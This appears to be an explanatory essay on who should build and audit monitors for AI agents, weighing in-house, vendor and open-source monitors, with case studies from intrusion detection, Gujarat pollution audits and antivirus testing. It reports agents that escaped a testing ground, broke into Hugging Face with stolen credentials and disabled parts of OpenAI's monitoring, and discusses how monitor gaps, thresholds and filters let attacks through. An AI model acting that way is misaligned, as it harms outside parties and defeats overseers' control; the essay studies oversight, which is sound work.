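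Training a probe takes labelled examples as well as access to the model. Real examples of harmful agent sessions are scarce, and a developer that has the model's weights may still lack good examples of fraud at a bank. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested a way to avoid labelling by choosing single neurons, the units inside a layer, according to what makes them respond. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

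The weights matter because the activations exist only inside the computers that run the model. A customer who rents the model over the internet receives only text. Running that text through another model doesn't help, because the trained w doesn't fit the other model's activations. Even with open weights, the builder must also control the software that serves the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from an open model with a trillion parameters, which required changes to the serving software. A deployer that uses an open model through a cloud host would need the host's help.

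In October 2026 Goodfire reported that its probes on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions. The probes cost about $185 per million exchanges, against about $200,000 for the alternative in the comparison. A deployer would also need to know the false-alarm rate, because genuine hacking sessions are rare. And a session devoted to hacking is probably easier to recognise than one in which an agent quietly exceeds its instructions. But the result does show that an outside company can build a monitor that uses a model's internals, provided the developer has published the weights.

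When an agent's weights are closed, vendors can use another model's activations as a partial substitute for the agent's own. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, feeds users' interactions with their agents to a small open model, Llama 8B, and classifies that model's activations. This worked better in every category than asking the same model for a verdict, and it was competitive with one of the company's larger detection systems. The false-alarm rate was still quite high, so Zenity Labs recommends the method only as one layer of a larger system. Even with better training, the method can't reveal information that the agent has but keeps out of the text, because the activations show only how Llama represents that text.

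### What guard models miss without agent data

A builder with no access to agents' sessions may train its detector on the wrong data. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that general models were better than existing guard models at judging agent trajectories, even though guard models are built to make safety judgments.

The laboratory's explanation is that earlier guard models, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, learned mostly to judge whether the last message in a conversation is safe. An agent can delete a database halfway through a session and finish with a polite summary, so a guard that checks only the summary finds nothing wrong. *AgentDoG* instead counts a trajectory as unsafe if the agent behaves unsafely at any step.

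The older models' categories of harm also fit agents poorly. They suit what a chatbot might say, but the danger of an agent's action depends on its setting. Earlier lists of agent risks often put prompt injection, which is a source of risk, beside unauthorised access, which is something the agent does as a result. *AgentDoG* labels sources and results separately. One of its categories covers tools that are harmless in general but inappropriate in a particular setting, which a guard model can recognise only if it knows the setting.

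The laboratory trained guard models on synthesised and collected trajectories, and they outperformed earlier models on its tests. The laboratory also created one of the three benchmarks, so some of the advantage may come from using the same scheme for training and testing. Still, an open project closed much of the gap without access to any deployer's logs. The older guard models therefore seem to have needed suitable training data more than inside access.

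It is unclear whether guard models released later in 2026 have changed the comparison with general models. The SingGuard models, for instance, were made for agent threats but check one message at a time, so they do not solve the problem that *AgentDoG* describes.

### A security firm's own rules and the ones it bought

The premise about local knowledge has better evidence from network intrusion detection than from AI. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a security firm that monitored hundreds of clients' networks. The firm used rules, each describing a pattern in traffic that should raise an alert. It bought some from two leading suppliers, Emerging Threats and VRT, and its own staff wrote others.

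The study covers about 130,000 rules, with records of the firm's own rules going back to 2008. Between mid-2009 and mid-2018, the rules raised more than 62 million alerts. Analysts thought 1.2% of the alerts were worth investigating and grouged those into about 150,000 incidents. They labelled each incident, from false positive to successful attack. Of the incidents, 13,589 carried a real risk to the client, and 106 were successful attacks.

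Vermeer and colleagues calculated each rule's precision, meaning the share of its incidents that were true positives, and averaged the results for each source:

| Source of rules | Average precision |
|---|---|
| The firm's own | 0.74 |
| Emerging Threats | 0.68 |
| VRT | 0.65 |

The firm's own rules made up only 3% of all the rules on record, but at least one of them appeared in 27% of true-positive incidents. An analyst told interviewers that the firm's rules accounted for 30% to 40% of the cases it passed on to clients. The firm wrote these rules to detect advanced threats to its clients that it thought the suppliers neglected. Its rule writers also worked alongside the analysts who handled the false alarms.

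These numbers are weaker evidence for the value of local knowledge than they first appear. The average counts every rule equally, so if one rule appears in a single real incident and another appears in 1,000 incidents of which 500 are real, their average precision is 0.75, although only about half of the incidents are real. The study also defines true positives generously, including incidents that analysts labelled "not interesting". The totals are also hard to reconcile. Analysts labelled 16% of incidents false positives, yet the study counts only 69,471, or 46%, as true positives, and there are too few undetermined cases to explain the difference.

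The comparison has several problems. The firm chose which threats to write rules for, while the suppliers tried to cover nearly everything, so 0.74 doesn't measure how well the firm would have done at the suppliers' job. The firm's own rules could be noisy too, as they included 164 of the 672 rules that produced 80% of all alerts. The records of the bought rules begin only in 2018, around the time the alert data ends, so rules that suppliers had already deleted are missing. No one knows how many attacks escaped every ruleset.

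The study also doesn't really compare in-house with vendor-supplied monitoring, because the security firm was itself a vendor to the organisations whose networks it watched. It had local knowledge because it saw their traffic every day and investigated their incidents. An outside company with such access can evidently learn a good deal about its clients.

The firm's rules were useful partly because different builders looked for different things. Only about 60 of nearly 115,000 detection patterns appeared in more than one source. This count overstates the difference, because two rules can detect the same attack with different patterns. But an earlier comparison by Gashi and Asad, which Vermeer and colleagues cite, also found very little overlap between four open and commercial rulesets in either their patterns or their alerts.

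Detection rules bought from a supplier leave considerable gaps, even against known attacks. *Variables influencing the effectiveness of signature-based network intrusion detection systems* (Sommestad, Holm and Steinvall, 2022) reports a test of 1,143 exploit attempts against 12 rulesets from two suppliers, Emerging Threats and VRT, for Snort, a widely used open-source detection engine. In their default form, the Emerging Threats rulesets raised a top-priority alert for 39% of the attempts, and the VRT rulesets for 31%. Whether the exploit was publicly known helped to predict detection. These gaps give a deployer a reason to add its own rules, but the study didn't test any in-house rulesets, so it provides no evidence that such additions would work.

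Knowing the customer's systems doesn't fix every noisy detection rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen et al., 2025) studied the rules at a commercial security operations centre and drew on interviews with their designers. It found that rules caused more unnecessary work when they detected an indirect sign of an attack, didn't limit repeated alerts, or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A competent vendor can fix most of these problems without knowing the customer, but telling whether an attack succeeded is harder because it can depend on what the customer's machines were running.

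### What a vendor learns from other customers

Although the security firm's own rules were present in 27% of true-positive incidents, the firm found the other 73% with bought rules alone. A company that had relied entirely on its own rules would have missed most of what this one caught.

Suppliers have this advantage because they see attacks on many organisations. Suppose that a new method of hijacking agents hits one organisation in 500 each year. A single deployer has a 0.2% chance of seeing it that year, while a supplier with 1,000 customers should expect two cases. All 100 of the Emerging Threats updates that Vermeer and colleagues sampled added new intelligence of this kind, such as the addresses of malicious servers. Pooled data can also give every customer the same blind spots, but a deployer on its own may have no data on rare attacks.

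The advantage will probably be smaller for agent monitors, at least for now. A malicious address is malicious at every bank, while a command to delete old branches can be right at one company and disastrous at another. Privacy also limits what vendors can learn, and Apollo presumably learns little from customers who keep session records on their own machines. The largest developers may see more agent traffic than any independent vendor, so wide experience is as much a reason to use the developer's monitor as to buy one from a third party.

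### Getting access by agreement

A deployer can share some of this information by contract, giving a vendor its logs and policies if its lawyers agree. Developers can also give outsiders access, as OpenAI has done with its four embedded assessors. But that access is limited to a few approved evaluators, and it doesn't give a bank's vendor activations to check every day.

Mitiga, a security vendor, asked AI companies for a feed of their models' internal signals. Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reports that no such feed existed ten weeks later. Mitiga would profit from one, and ten weeks is a short time for a request this large. But a deployer choosing a monitor today can't assume that the monitor's vendor will get a feed.

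A developer could keep its weights private by training a probe on the vendor's labelled examples, running it on its own computers and sending the vendor only the scores. This would combine the vendor's knowledge of attacks with the developer's access to the model. The vendor would depend on the developer to run the probe properly and to retrain it for each new model.

A developer can also give an outside company access by buying it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire held talks in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. An acquisition would give Goodfire access to OpenAI's models, but its probes would then be in-house monitors when used on OpenAI's own agents.

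### Whether insiders use what they have

An organisation can have useful information and not use it. After the July break-in, OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The system wasn't running on those agents at the time, so the break-in happened even though OpenAI had the access that the case for in-house monitoring is based on.

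The same may be true of the model's internals. Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report on the incident or in OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. This is indirect evidence that nobody read the internals, since a report can leave out work that someone did. Immature tools were probably part of the reason. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models, agents and long reasoning. However, the monitor OpenAI described in October does start with probes, which read a model's internals.

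Most deployers have far fewer specialists than OpenAI. Even the security firm in the Dutch study seems to have had only a handful of people who wrote or managed rules. The researchers asked each interviewee for further names until no new ones came up. They interviewed seven people, and two others didn't reply. That small group produced about 2,000 rules over more than a decade. A hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer is unlikely to employ even one person who does this work.

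Language models make local knowledge easier to use, because an administrator who knows which servers hold customer data can enter that into auto mode or Watcher in ordinary English. Someone who knows the organisation still has to notice when the list of servers changes and judge whether an alert describes normal work, whoever built the detector. A deployer with one engineer to spare will probably make better use of that engineer's knowledge by having them configure a bought monitor than build one.

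## Independence: whether the builder gains from finding nothing

A builder that can see everything an agent does may still benefit from overlooking some of it. A monitor has organisational independence when the people who build and maintain it don't depend on anyone who would lose from what they find. The test is who pays them, who appoints them and who can dismiss them. If the manager responsible for releasing an agent has all three powers, the monitor has no organisational independence, however honest its staff are.

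People also call a monitor independent when the agent can't alter it, its log or its settings. This is technical separation, and a monitor can have it without having a disinterested builder, or the reverse. For example, a company can run its monitor on servers that no agent can reach and still let its head of product set the threshold, or a vendor with no stake in the agent can sell a monitor that runs on the same machine as the agent. Technical separation failed when OpenAI's agents disabled parts of the company's monitoring system, and hiring an outside builder would not by itself have prevented that.

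### What a true alert costs

The argument against in-house monitors is that a true alert can harm the company that raises it. The alert may delay a release, embarrass the company or show a court that the company knew about a problem. So the builder has a reason to set the alert threshold high, leave the traffic most likely to trigger such alerts unmonitored or give reviewers too little time.

A small model shows how far this could move the threshold. Suppose a monitor gives an action probability p of being harmful, and stopping it costs c in lost work. If the action is harmful, stopping it saves the company L and saves outsiders E, but the alert costs the company A in delay, embarrassment or legal exposure. A company that counts only its own money stops the action when

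p × (L − A) > c

Someone who counted everyone's losses, and ignored the company's embarrassment, would stop it when

p × (L + E) > c

If c = $50, L = $10,000, A = $5,000 and E = $90,000, the company stops actions with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, while the second rule stops those with more than a 0.05% chance. The company's threshold is 20 times higher even though nobody has lied or broken a rule. If A is larger than L, the company has no financial reason to stop any action.

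Liability narrows the gap. If the company also had to pay for outsiders' losses, its threshold in this example would fall to about 0.05%. But outsiders can claim compensation only if they learn of the harm and trace it to the agent, and the best evidence may be in the company's own log. The conflict of interest is stronger in after-the-fact review than in blocking, because the harm has usually happened by the time a reviewer reads the log. Finding it then saves the company less money but embarrasses it just as much.

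### When the company is the first victim

Defenders of in-house monitoring can reply that agents mostly work on their own company's systems, so the company suffers first when an agent goes wrong. This is true of some harms. A developer whose agents sabotage its research loses months of work, and a bank whose agent deletes its records has to rebuild them. In these cases L is large and E is small, so the company wants a sensitive monitor for its own sake.

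The reply doesn't work for harm to outsiders. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents in the July break-in escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. The intrusion affected Hugging Face first. OpenAI later got bad publicity and used extra computing for monitoring, but a company faces such consequences only for harms that come to light. If an agent misleads a bank's borrowers or leaks a stranger's personal data, its deployer may never suffer for it.

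Even internal harms don't hurt everyone in a company equally. An alert this week hurts a team with a launch date, even though the company as a whole benefits from it over the following year.

OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Its staff found the gap in their monitor's coverage before outside reviewers arrived, and the company disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of the system. A builder intent on finding nothing would have done neither. Still, OpenAI made the disclosure in October, when it was already under close public scrutiny, and a company without that scrutiny might have kept quiet.

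### Vendors and the customers who pay them

An outside vendor has no release of its own that a finding could delay, but the customer whose agents it watches chose it, pays it and can cancel the contract. This is a problem when the customer would rather not know what the monitor finds, but harmless when the customer wants the truth, as a bank does about its own lost records. A vendor also has a commercial reason to make its monitor raise fewer alarms, because customers notice false alarms every day but rarely notice missed harms.

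A vendor may keep little independence from its customers. For example, customers of Apollo's Watcher can't turn off its blocking of the most severe actions, but they can probably weaken that blocking by rewriting the grading prompts.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's Watcher also monitors OpenAI's Codex. Apollo could gain from finding that OpenAI detects such behaviour badly, since weak in-house monitoring is a reason to buy Watcher. But that finding could also hurt Apollo, which needs OpenAI's cooperation to make Watcher work with Codex and OpenAI's consent to any further evaluation. It's hard to say which incentive is stronger.

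OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits some of the damage. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI also has a protocol on cooling-off periods for its assessors.

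Goodfire is in an odder position because OpenAI has considered buying it. Mowshowitz relays a report that the price was over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in favour of its independence. But Goodfire now assesses a company that may make another offer. Its findings also go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work.

### The Kaspersky ban

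A customer may also distrust a vendor because someone else could give it orders. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. The department's public case was mostly about what Russia's government could make the company do. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a machine and constantly receives new instructions, so a government that controlled the vendor could collect data, install malicious code or hold back updates.

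Kaspersky denied being a threat and said the decision reflected politics and theoretical concerns rather than a review of its products. It had already opened centres where governments could inspect its source code. Inspection could not resolve the worry, which was about future updates and orders from Moscow.

In a known case from 2014, the software also collected secrets in the ordinary course of its work. It uploaded an archive containing US intelligence hacking tools from a home computer in the United States because the archive looked like malware. Kaspersky said it deleted the files once its analysts realised what they were. Even if it did, a detector that sends suspicious material to its maker will sometimes send material the customer would never have shared.

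An agent monitor carries a similar risk because it may read source code, customer records and passwords, and a vendor that hosts the logs holds all of that data. A deployer should therefore ask which governments and parent companies can compel the vendor, as well as who pays it.

Open weights reduce how much a monitor's user has to trust its builder. A US bank that runs Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on its own machines sends Alibaba no data and gets an update only when it chooses to download one. The bank still has to trust how Alibaba trained the model, because a deliberate blind spot would be hard to find by inspecting the weights.

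### Open projects and their funders

AI developers fund several of the best-known open monitors, including Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Each developer decides which harms its monitor's published categories cover, which cases go into the tests and when updates stop. It has little reason to pay for a test set full of its own agents' failures.

The funder of an open project can't set anyone's threshold, though, and a deployer who dislikes the categories can change them. A conflict of interest is therefore likely to leave some work undone, which an outsider can do if another funder pays for it.

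### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts inspectors comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different way of hiring the auditors, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

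The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, well below the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

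The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules.

| | Usual system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
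| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ran from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To learn how honest auditors were under the usual system, the researchers also sent engineers, unannounced, to re-measure pollution at a sample of plants outside the reform. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the engineers found.

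Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. The result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the same auditors were more honest under the reform. This is strong evidence that the arrangement, rather than the auditors' character, produced the false reports.

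Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also think each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor's reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

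Some of this applies to monitoring AI agents, although once a detector's builder has fixed its model, prompt and threshold, it treats a paying customer's agent the same as any other. People can still be lenient when they choose which traffic it monitors, where to set the threshold and which alerts to follow up, so those are the choices to re-check.

Copying the re-checks directly would not work well because harm is much rarer than pollution. In the earlier illustration of 10 million trajectories with 100 harmful ones, a random 20% sample would contain 2 million trajectories, only about 20 of them harmful. A checker would learn much more for the same effort by planting known harmful cases.

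Random assignment works better for choosing who tests a monitor than for choosing the monitor itself. A deployer can't easily switch monitors each year, because each one has to fit the deployer's agents and systems, but it can accept a different tester.

The lesson about price applies here almost unchanged. METR found after the July break-in that reading agents' transcripts thoroughly is expensive, so a company that offers a fraction of what a review costs should expect the reviewers to read much less.

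Gujarat also had a regulator that received the audits and could close a plant, whereas an ordinary deployer's monitor reports to the deployer. The experiment is therefore most relevant to harms that fall on outsiders, as pollution does, and much less relevant to a bank that wants to know whether its own data is safe.

### Internal audit

A company can make some of its staff more independent by changing whom they report to. Internal auditors, who are common at large banks and listed companies, check whether a company's controls work. They report directly to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out three ways for an AI developer to staff an internal audit team.

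A company can give the job to a team of its own employees, who can see sensitive material without it leaving the company but depend on the company for their careers. It can instead hire an outside provider for the whole job, which looks more independent but exposes more of the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

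Such an audit would cover the monitoring of agents. The auditors would check, for example, whether the log captures all the traffic it should and whether someone acts on serious alerts, but they would not judge each alert. Major models appear about every 110 days by Gomez and colleagues' figures, so an auditor who came once a year would miss about three releases between visits.

Companies that sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessing.

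Internal audit works well when a product team wants to hide a problem from the rest of the company, but less well when the whole company would like to hide it, because the board is also responsible for how well the company does. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies, a description that fits much of the industry.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

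An employer's power to dismiss safety researchers became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three of them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

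OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told *Fortune* that there was a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the break-in. ABC News quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not given specifics.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. They say OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. They also say that Balesni was coordinating with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable,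 with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

An outsider can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI investigated the matter itself and hasn't published its findings. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but OpenAI was the subject of METR's investigation, and it alone decided whether METR's main contact had behaved properly. Professional standards for internal audit reduce this problem by having the board approve the chief auditor's removal, and a similar rule could cover staff who work with outside investigators. The letter also asks for written rules on how employees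 may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whoever is right about these three.

OpenAI has continued to work with METR, although Korbak and colleagues feared that it would use the firings to end that work or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

Assessors got less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that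 they can ask to speak to more people. Nothing public shows that the firings caused the narrower terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms. Transluce is financially independent in that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It is much less independent in staffing, because OpenAI must approve the people it sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will send an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

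OpenAI had also set much of the agenda. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security hole but harder to justify for a finding that a monitor has missed most of what it should catch, at least where outsiders are relying on the monitor.

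### Independent verification organisations

Some US legislators have proposed taking part of this choice away from developers through independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would approve to check AI companies against safety standards. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a version called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The state's attorney general would approve them, partly on the basis of their independence from the AI industry. Developers of the models they certified would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

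The bill had not become law by the end of 2025. California enacted another AI safety law that year, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits. In the US Senate, the VET AI Act of 2024 would have required the government's standards institute to write voluntary guidelines for outside verification, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

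The Gujarat results help show a weakness in SB 813's design. Developers could choose among several approved bodies, and a certificate would help them a great deal in court, so the most lenient body might win the most business. The attorney general could withdraw approval, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors and still received false reports. A stronger version would charge developers a common fee, assign the verifier at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

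## Auditability: who can check that a monitor works

Even a verifier with no stake in the result needs some way to check the monitor. Auditability is how far someone other than the builder can find out what a monitor does and how well it works. It depends on whether that outsider can do four things:

1. Read the rules that tell the detector what to flag.
2. Test the detector on cases of their own.
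3. Confirm that the version they tested is the one running.
4. See what happened to its alerts.

| Can an outsider... | In-house | Vendor-supplied | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules? | Only if the company shows them | Customers often can, at least in part | Yes, if the release includes them |
| Test the detector? | Only by invitation | Customers can | Yes |
| Confirm the running version? | Only with access to the company's systems | Customers can if they run it themselves, but not easily if the vendor hosts it | Only with access to the deployer's systems |
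| See what happened to alerts? | Only with access to the company's records | Customers can see their own | Only with access to the deployer's records |

An in-house monitor is the hardest to check because one organisation controls all four answers. The two researchers who examined OpenAI's monitor in July could read its code and prompts because OpenAI let them.

A customer who buys a monitor from a vendor is also an outsider. Watcher's customers can read the prompts given to its grading models and plant harmful cases to see what it catches. A regulator, or a person whose data the agent handles, has no such access unless the customer or the vendor grants it. Hosting also matters for the third question, because a vendor that runs the detector on its own servers can change it after a customer has tested it.

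### What open code leaves out

Suppose a bank announces that it watches its agents with Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model. Anyone can download the model, read its list of harms and run a thousand test cases through it. They can answer the first two questions about Llama Guard this way, but they learn little about how the bank uses it.

The bank chooses the score at which the monitor raises an alert, and a high threshold can make a good detector nearly useless. The bank can also change the monitor's rules, for instance by deleting fraud from the list of harms in the prompt. An auditor who only confirmed that the bank's copy of the weights matched Meta's would miss that change.

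Coverage is just as hard to see from outside. The public code would be the same if the bank had connected the monitor to its customer-service agent but forgotten its coding agent, or if it sent every alert to a mailbox that nobody opens.

An open detector is still easier to audit. Outsiders can find and publish its weaknesses before any deployer gives them access, and an auditor who has access can compare the bank's settings with those of the public version. The bank could also publish its settings, though that might help an attacker.

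### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

The companies with the most closely studied in-house monitors disclose only part of what an outsider needs to check them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about monitoring their own agents this way.

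Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks. Someone writes a transcript in which an agent does something harmful, such as sabotaging safety research, and the company checks whether the monitor flags it. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer.

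According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and filters reduce these to about 50 that people review. If the filters chose at random, a flagged attack would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. They presumably do far better than that, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

OpenAI's main public evidence that its monitor works is that it flagged everything employees had reported. GovAI also considers this evidence weak, because employees may catch only obvious cases.

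A hypothetical example shows how much the missing figures matter. A company plants 1,000 harmful transcripts.

| Stage | Share passed on | Transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | | 1,000 |
| The monitor flags them | 90% | 900 |
| Later filters send them to a person | 60% | 540 |
| Reviewers escalate them | 80% | 432 |

The company could truthfully publish a 90% detection rate even though only 43% of the attacks led anyone to act. If the monitor also covered only 80% of the agents' traffic, only about 35% of real attacks of the same kind would lead anyone to act.

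In this example, improving the filters would also help more than improving the detector. A perfect detector would raise the 43% only to 48%, while filters that forwarded 90% of flagged attacks would raise it to 65%. However, better filtering could greatly increase reviewers' workload if it meant giving them many more harmless transcripts to read.

An agent that misbehaves repeatedly is easier to catch. If errors are independent, reviewers have about an 82% chance of escalating at least one of three attempts. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a filter that discards one attack will tend to discard similar ones.

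GovAI recommends that companies report four figures and meet one condition:

1. The share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. The share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.
5. The synthetic attacks should resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might make.

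The fifth is the hardest to meet, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks to compare with. If the synthetic attacks are too crude, the second and third figures will look better than they should. An outsider would therefore want to see some of the test transcripts as well as the scores.

The July visitors have already estimated the first figure for OpenAI. They needed access to OpenAI's systems and could give only a wide range for its strongest models, which suggests that coverage is hard to measure even with that access.

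### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's verdict is worth more if readers know how much the auditor was able to check. In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels apply to whole companies, but they translate readily into statements about a monitor:

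| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could say about a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the system and a few internal documents | It caught most of the cases we planted |
| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The version we tested is the one running, and staff handled the alerts we sampled as the policy requires |
| AAL-3 | Years; any system, record or decision | It has watched all major deployments throughout, and we would notice a significant change |
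| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | All this holds even if the company has tried to deceive us |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and can catch the company reporting only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is hiding anything. Only the top level is meant to rule out determined deception.

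Brundage and colleagues list several ways an accurate audit can mislead. One is configuration drift, in which the system changes after the test. A company might relax a filter's threshold, swap in a different safety classifier or route some users' requests to another model. Any of these changes could invalidate an earlier audit of a monitor, so the two highest levels include automatic checks for them.

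An audit can also mislead if the auditor tests the best-behaved system and treats it as typical. An auditor who tested OpenAI's coding monitor in June might have reported good results. That audit would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitor on them.

Cost will limit the use of the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought both could be in 2027 if investment began soon.

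OpenAI's outside reviews don't fit neatly into one level. The July visit was as short as a typical AAL-1 audit, but it gave the visitors more access than an AAL-1 auditor might get. A bank that wants to check one monitor needs much less than any of this. Its own auditors could plant a few hundred cases and follow them to the review queue.

### Antivirus testers and the vendors they graded

Antivirus products were easier for outsiders to test because anyone could buy a copy, run it on a collection of malicious files and count what it caught, without the vendor's permission. Testers also had the same product as customers, which largely settled the third audit question, at least until the next update.

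AV-Comparatives, an independent antivirus tester, first published regular public results in 2004, according to its *Anniversary Report 2004-2023*. Its early tests measured only how many malicious files a product detected. In 2008 it began to include false alarms (AV-Comparatives, 2015). If a test doesn't count false alarms, a product can do well by flagging almost anything.

Choosing what to test on was harder. In 2006 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had a laboratory create 5,500 new viruses, most of them variants of known ones. Its publisher thought it pointless to test products only on viruses they already had signatures for, according to Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*. Vendors can't update signatures instantly, so customers also need a product that recognises new viruses.

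The vendors all disliked the idea because they had long opposed creating new viruses for any purpose. Seltzer (2006) wrote in *Ethics and Virus Testing* that many people in the field had thought of doing the same thing but had never done it. The ethical objection is weaker for agent monitors because a synthetic transcript only describes harm that never happened, whereas a new virus can escape and infect someone's computer.

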